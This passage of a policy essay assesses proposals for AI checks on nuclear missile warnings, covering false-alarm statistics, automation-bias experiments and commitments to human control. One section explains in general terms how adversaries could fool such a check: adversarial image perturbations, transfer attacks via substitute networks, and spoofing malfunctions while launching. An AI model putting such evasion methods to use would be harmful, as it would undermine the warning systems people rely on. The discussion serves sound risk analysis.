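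Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, was the most sceptical. When he wrote, the Pentagon was requesting $7 billion for a single year of NC3 modernisation. It also planned to connect nuclear command with a new network for conventional forces, which would collect sensor data and eventually recommend responses. Klare feared that a human would keep the final authority in name while machines assessed the enemy's intentions and narrowed the choices. He also imagined a "flash war", in which each side's software mistook the other's precautions for preparations to attack and ordered more precautions in response.

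Klare's concern applies to Sankaran's adviser too, since a president who trusted it would partly be trusting its designers. But a program that offered a second explanation for an alarm would widen the president's choices, which is the opposite of what Klare feared. They disagree most sharply over Petrov. Sankaran wanted software to supply the sort of doubt Petrov had, and Klare writes that machines are not capable of it. Klare's claim is too sweeping, because a program can assign a low probability to an attack by five missiles. He is more convincing when he says that software handles intent and context poorly, such as whether a troop movement is routine or the start of an attack, which is the kind of question Perroots faced in 1983.

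| Work | What AI would do | Who decides on a launch | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaran | Look for evidence of a false alarm | The president | AI can add little |
| Geist and Lohn | Advise on escalation; improve warning | Human leaders | Not a main concern |
| Lowther and McGiffin | Detect an attack and order a preset response | The president, in advance | Becoming too short for people |
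| O'Brien | Sort and connect intelligence | Human leaders | Not much shorter than before; gain more by other means |
| Reiner and Wehsener | Support communications and data analysis | Human leaders | Not a main concern |
| Horowitz and colleagues | Process warnings and transmit orders | Human leaders | AI can lengthen or shorten it |
| Klare | Little in nuclear decisions until it is safer | Human leaders, in practice as well as name | Faster machines add to the danger |

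### Reposts and citations

Sankaran's essay attracted little visible attention. War News Updates reposted its opening on 5 May in *Should Artificial Intelligence Play An Important Role In Nuclear Weapons Command* (2019), and a second blog (2019) posted the same text under the same title that month. No reply devoted to the essay is known.

Hruby and Miller's August 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, cites the essay once, in an endnote to its discussion of early warning systems. This is the only known citation and is slight evidence of influence, though other specialist studies may also cite the essay.

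The dead-hand article had a much livelier reception. Within two weeks, Field (2019) wrote in *Strangelove redux*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that two experts wanted to give AI control of the launch button. O'Brien's rebuttal followed in less than a month, and Reiner and Wehsener also took the article as their starting point. Air University, the US Air Force's own university, reproduced the article online as *America Needs a Dead Hand*.

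These writers were not debating Sankaran. Lowther and McGiffin, O'Brien, and Reiner and Wehsener do not name him. Klare cites Geist and Lohn, Lowther and McGiffin, and Horowitz and colleagues, but not Sankaran. Horowitz and colleagues do not cite him either, and their interest in automation and nuclear risk predates his essay, since they discussed an early draft of their paper at a workshop in January 2018.

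## Whether an AI check on alarms would work

Sankaran wanted to train his algorithm on earlier false alerts and warning failures. The American system has produced many. Hart and Goldwater reported 78 conferences in 1979 alone about detections that might have threatened North America, and none of the detections was an attack. Decades of these records would give an algorithm many examples of false alarms but no example of a nuclear missile attack, because none has ever happened.

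Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concludes that developers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated data, which makes hidden flaws more likely. They would need simulated data more for identifying attacks than for detecting launches. Sensors have recorded many real launches, and NORAD's computers were already comparing new heat signatures with old ones in 1980. But developers could use only simulations to train software to tell an attack from an exercise like the Soviet one of March 1980.

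Simulated data would have been a poor guide in November 1979, when the false alarm was a simulated attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, argues that an AI combining all the early warning data would almost certainly have judged that alarm real. He assumes that the AI would have received the simulation instead of the real sensor data. But the satellites and radars showed no missiles that morning, so an AI with a direct feed from them would have had the same evidence that the officers used to dismiss the alarm.

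Testing the algorithm would be as hard as training it. Suppose it correctly classified 30 past alarms that it had not seen in training. An algorithm with an error rate of 9.5 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of doing the same (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score could not rule out an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. Ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 alarms, all classified correctly. The alarms would also have to be independent of one another, but those of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the same faulty circuit. There are no real attacks with which to test how often the algorithm would miss one. Developers could simulate a million attacks, but the results would only be as good as their guesses about how an enemy would attack.

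A 2026 language model would need less of this special training than Sankaran assumed. It could read an alert alongside maintenance logs, test schedules and intelligence reports, and suggest causes not seen in earlier alarms. That would help with new kinds of fault, but nobody could measure how often the model would mistake a real attack for a false alarm.

### What its answer would be worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the check correctly dismisses 95 per cent of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of real attacks. If 1 per cent of the alerts reaching it are real, then 10,000 alerts include 100 attacks and 9,900 false alarms. The check dismisses five of the attacks and 9,405 of the false alarms, so the chance that a dismissed alert is real is 5 in 9,410, or about 0.05 per cent. That chance is much higher when an attack already seems likely.

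| Chance of an attack before the check | After a "false alarm" result | After a "real attack" result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 16% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 95% | 50% | 99.7% |

In quiet times, a "real attack" result would usually be wrong. With 78 false alerts a year, the check would classify about four as real attacks. NORAD's officers called only four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, so the check would be no better than the human screening already in place.

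In a crisis the check could also make a launch more likely. In the earlier example, the president would launch only if more than 90 per cent sure of an attack. A president who was 50 per cent sure would wait anyway, so a "false alarm" result would change nothing, but a "real attack" result would raise the estimate to 95 per cent and permit a launch. The check could prevent a launch only if the president was already more than 90 per cent sure. At 95 per cent, for example, a "false alarm" result would lower the estimate to 50 per cent and the president would hold back. That second case is close to the situation Sankaran had in mind, in which leaders feel "overwhelming fear of an impending attack".

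An advocate that always argued for a false alarm would leave each figure in the first column exactly where it was.

### Independent evidence and deception

These calculations assume that the check does not make the same errors as the warning system. The lighting conditions that misled the Soviet computers in 1983 could also have misled a second program reading the same satellite data. The officers would then have had two warnings that seemed to confirm each other but came from the same mistake.

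Sankaran's proposal therefore depends on the "other diverse perspectives" that he mentions but does not define. Lin similarly thinks that recognising a training exercise as a false alarm requires looking beyond the sensor data. Some of the useful evidence would be ordinary, such as a list of the tests running on NORAD's computers, which might have helped in 1979. Other evidence, such as whether an adversary's leaders had taken shelter or its submarines had left port, would require good intelligence and more interpretation.

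An enemy might also try to fool the check, a danger that Geist and Lohn had raised in 2018. Sankaran later explained how this could work in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024), an article written with Steve Fetter, a policy scholar at the University of Maryland. They write that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. An attacker who doesn't know how the network works can build a substitute that does the same job, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the original, because such inputs often fool both. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against these attacks.

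Fooling a secret military system would be harder, since an attacker could not easily see how it had classified a trial input. Imitating a malfunction might be easier than hiding missiles. An attacker could break into the warning network, fill its screens with false readings like those of June 1980, and launch while the check was attributing the alarm to a faulty computer. Such a break-in has some precedent. According to Fetter and Sankaran, Israel reportedly disrupted the link between Syria's air-defence radars and their operators' screens in 2007, before bombing an unfinished reactor.

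If such a trick raised the share of attacks that the check missed from 5 to 50 per cent, a "false alarm" result would leave a 34 per cent chance of attack instead of 5 per cent, assuming that an attack and a false alarm were equally likely before the check. The president would not know which figure applied. It would be safer to treat the result as a reason to delay a launch, while still protecting the leadership and the retaliatory forces, than as proof that the danger had passed.

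### How people would use the advice

Even an accurate check would help only if people trusted it the right amount. Automation bias would lead them to trust it too much. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds for each round. In most rounds, after answering, they saw an opinion attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answers. Participants with the least AI background changed their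 answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer. After adjustment for differences such as AI background and practice scores, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for members of the public. Training may explain the gap, but the researchers did not test this directly.

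They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The public's figure comes from 1,592 trials, and participants should have received AI advice about 1,560 times in the easier rounds, since 702 people did five each and AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, who had no reason to change anything.

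The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often members of the public changed theirs. A false-alarm check could not have been extensively tested against real attacks, so well-trained officers might be right to discount its advice.

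Identifying aircraft in a survey is much less frightening than judging a nuclear alarm. The results also combine two kinds of bad advice, calling a friendly aircraft hostile and calling an enemy aircraft friendly. Only the second resembles wrong advice to hold back, so the experiment cannot show whether people would accept such advice more or less readily than the other kind.

There are reasons to think officers would accept an AI's advice to wait. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which should make such advice easier to follow. They also cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A false-alarm check could build up a record of constant accuracy, because dismissing an alarm has been right every time so far. Officers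 would then have little practice in doubting the check when a real attack came.

But frightened people may also ignore good advice to hold back. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. People first trust it too much, then too little after accidents and disappointments, and finally about the right amount. In the middle stage they might miss false warnings that better software could have caught, although Horowitz thinks a little excess distrust could be useful in missile warning. People need experience with a technology to reach the final stage, but they couldn't see how a false-alarm check performs in a real attack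 unless one happened.

### Recent positions and official commitments

By 2026 AI decision support was already in use in conventional war. Kahn and colleagues write that the US military reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively against Iran, and that it gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to get. Governments have been more careful about using AI with nuclear weapons, but their commitments still allow an AI adviser like the one Sankaran describes.

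In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every step that is critical to informing a president's nuclear decisions or carrying them out. Britain promised that political control would remain human, and France joined both countries in a similar statement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower point, which the Chinese account, quoted by Lin, describes as "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, also treats the agreement as an answer to the fear that leaders would leave such decisions to a machine. His *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) places that fear first among the public's concerns about AI and nuclear weapons.

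An adviser that only told a president that an alarm looked false would comply with all these promises. Lin imagines a much more worrying system that would also comply, in which software handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation and the president has no other information. The president would still make the decision but would have no independent basis for it, which was Garwin's complaint about the existing system. Lin also finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warnings. Similarly, a speaker on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that former heads of US Strategic Command all wanted humans to control launches, but that AI was spreading into threat identification and decision support.

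Jack Shanahan, the retired general who rejected a dead hand when he ran the Pentagon's AI centre, welcomes the 2024 agreement but stresses that it is not binding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) worries more about false confidence. AI outside the nuclear system could shape an intelligence report that later reached the president, perhaps without anyone in the room knowing. He therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would also matter for a false-alarm check, because its supposedly independent evidence might come from reports that similar software had helped to write.

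Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, who told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Cotton's emphasis on speed is almost the opposite of the prudence Sankaran stressed.

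Lin offers six tests for judging how risky a nuclear use of AI would be, and Sankaran's proposal does badly on four. The stakes are extreme, people would have little time to review the output, there is no ground truth for real attacks, and commercial fault-detection software offers only a partial model. The proposal does better on the other two tests. NORAD could switch off the added check and carry on as before, and a country whose submarines survived could still recover from wrong advice to wait, though it could not recall missiles launched on wrong advice to attack.

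Other writers are more hopeful about AI in general. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), argue that AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, provided designers allow for the weaknesses of both people and machines. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* urges the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate. This is a safer use than judging an alarm within minutes, because planners could do it long before a crisis and have time to question the output.

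Horowitz thinks a country's choices will depend largely on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a first strike. The more confident it is, the less reason it has to take risks with AI. Horowitz suggests that more vulnerable powers, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. A country with secure submarines can wait even without the AI's advice. This is a difficulty for Sankaran's idea, because countries that fear losing their weapons in a first strike need the advice more but take a greater risk in following it.

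### Sankaran's later work

Sankaran's 2024 article with Fetter discusses machine learning mainly as a way to find an enemy's mobile missile launchers, and does not return to the false-alarm adviser. Both men are sceptical of this use. An experimental US Air Force program they describe had trained on oblique views of a single missile. When testers gave it views of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right 25 per cent of the time but reported a 90 per cent success rate. Fetter and Sankaran also calculate that a program that mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, because there are so many other vehicles.

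Both problems would affect the adviser he proposed in 2019. Real attacks are even rarer among alarms than launchers are among trucks, and a real attack might look as unfamiliar to the software as the overhead views did. Fetter and Sankaran add that there would be no time to fix the software during a nuclear conflict. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot missile defence system needed eleven software changes to handle incoming missiles that broke up in flight.

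In their section on attack warning, they rely on better sensors instead. Large groups of small satellites in low orbit could detect launches and would be harder to destroy than the few big satellites now in use. Hypersonic gliders, however, would weaken the existing double check. On a path from a Russian missile base to the American silos at Minot, North Dakota, radar would detect a glider nine minutes later than an ordinary warhead. The glider would also arrive three minutes sooner, contrary to O'Brien's claim that it would be slower. The time between radar confirmation and the last moment for a launch order would fall from 14 minutes to two.

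Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might respond by dropping the radar requirement and relying on two infrared signals, one from the missile's launch and one from the hot glider in flight. They think different satellite systems could detect the two signals, and that this might be enough to confirm an attack. But because both signals are infrared, the warning system would lose some of the protection that comes from using different physical principles. An independent check would then be more valuable than it was in 2019, but it would have to work without radar data or finish within two minutes of receiving them.
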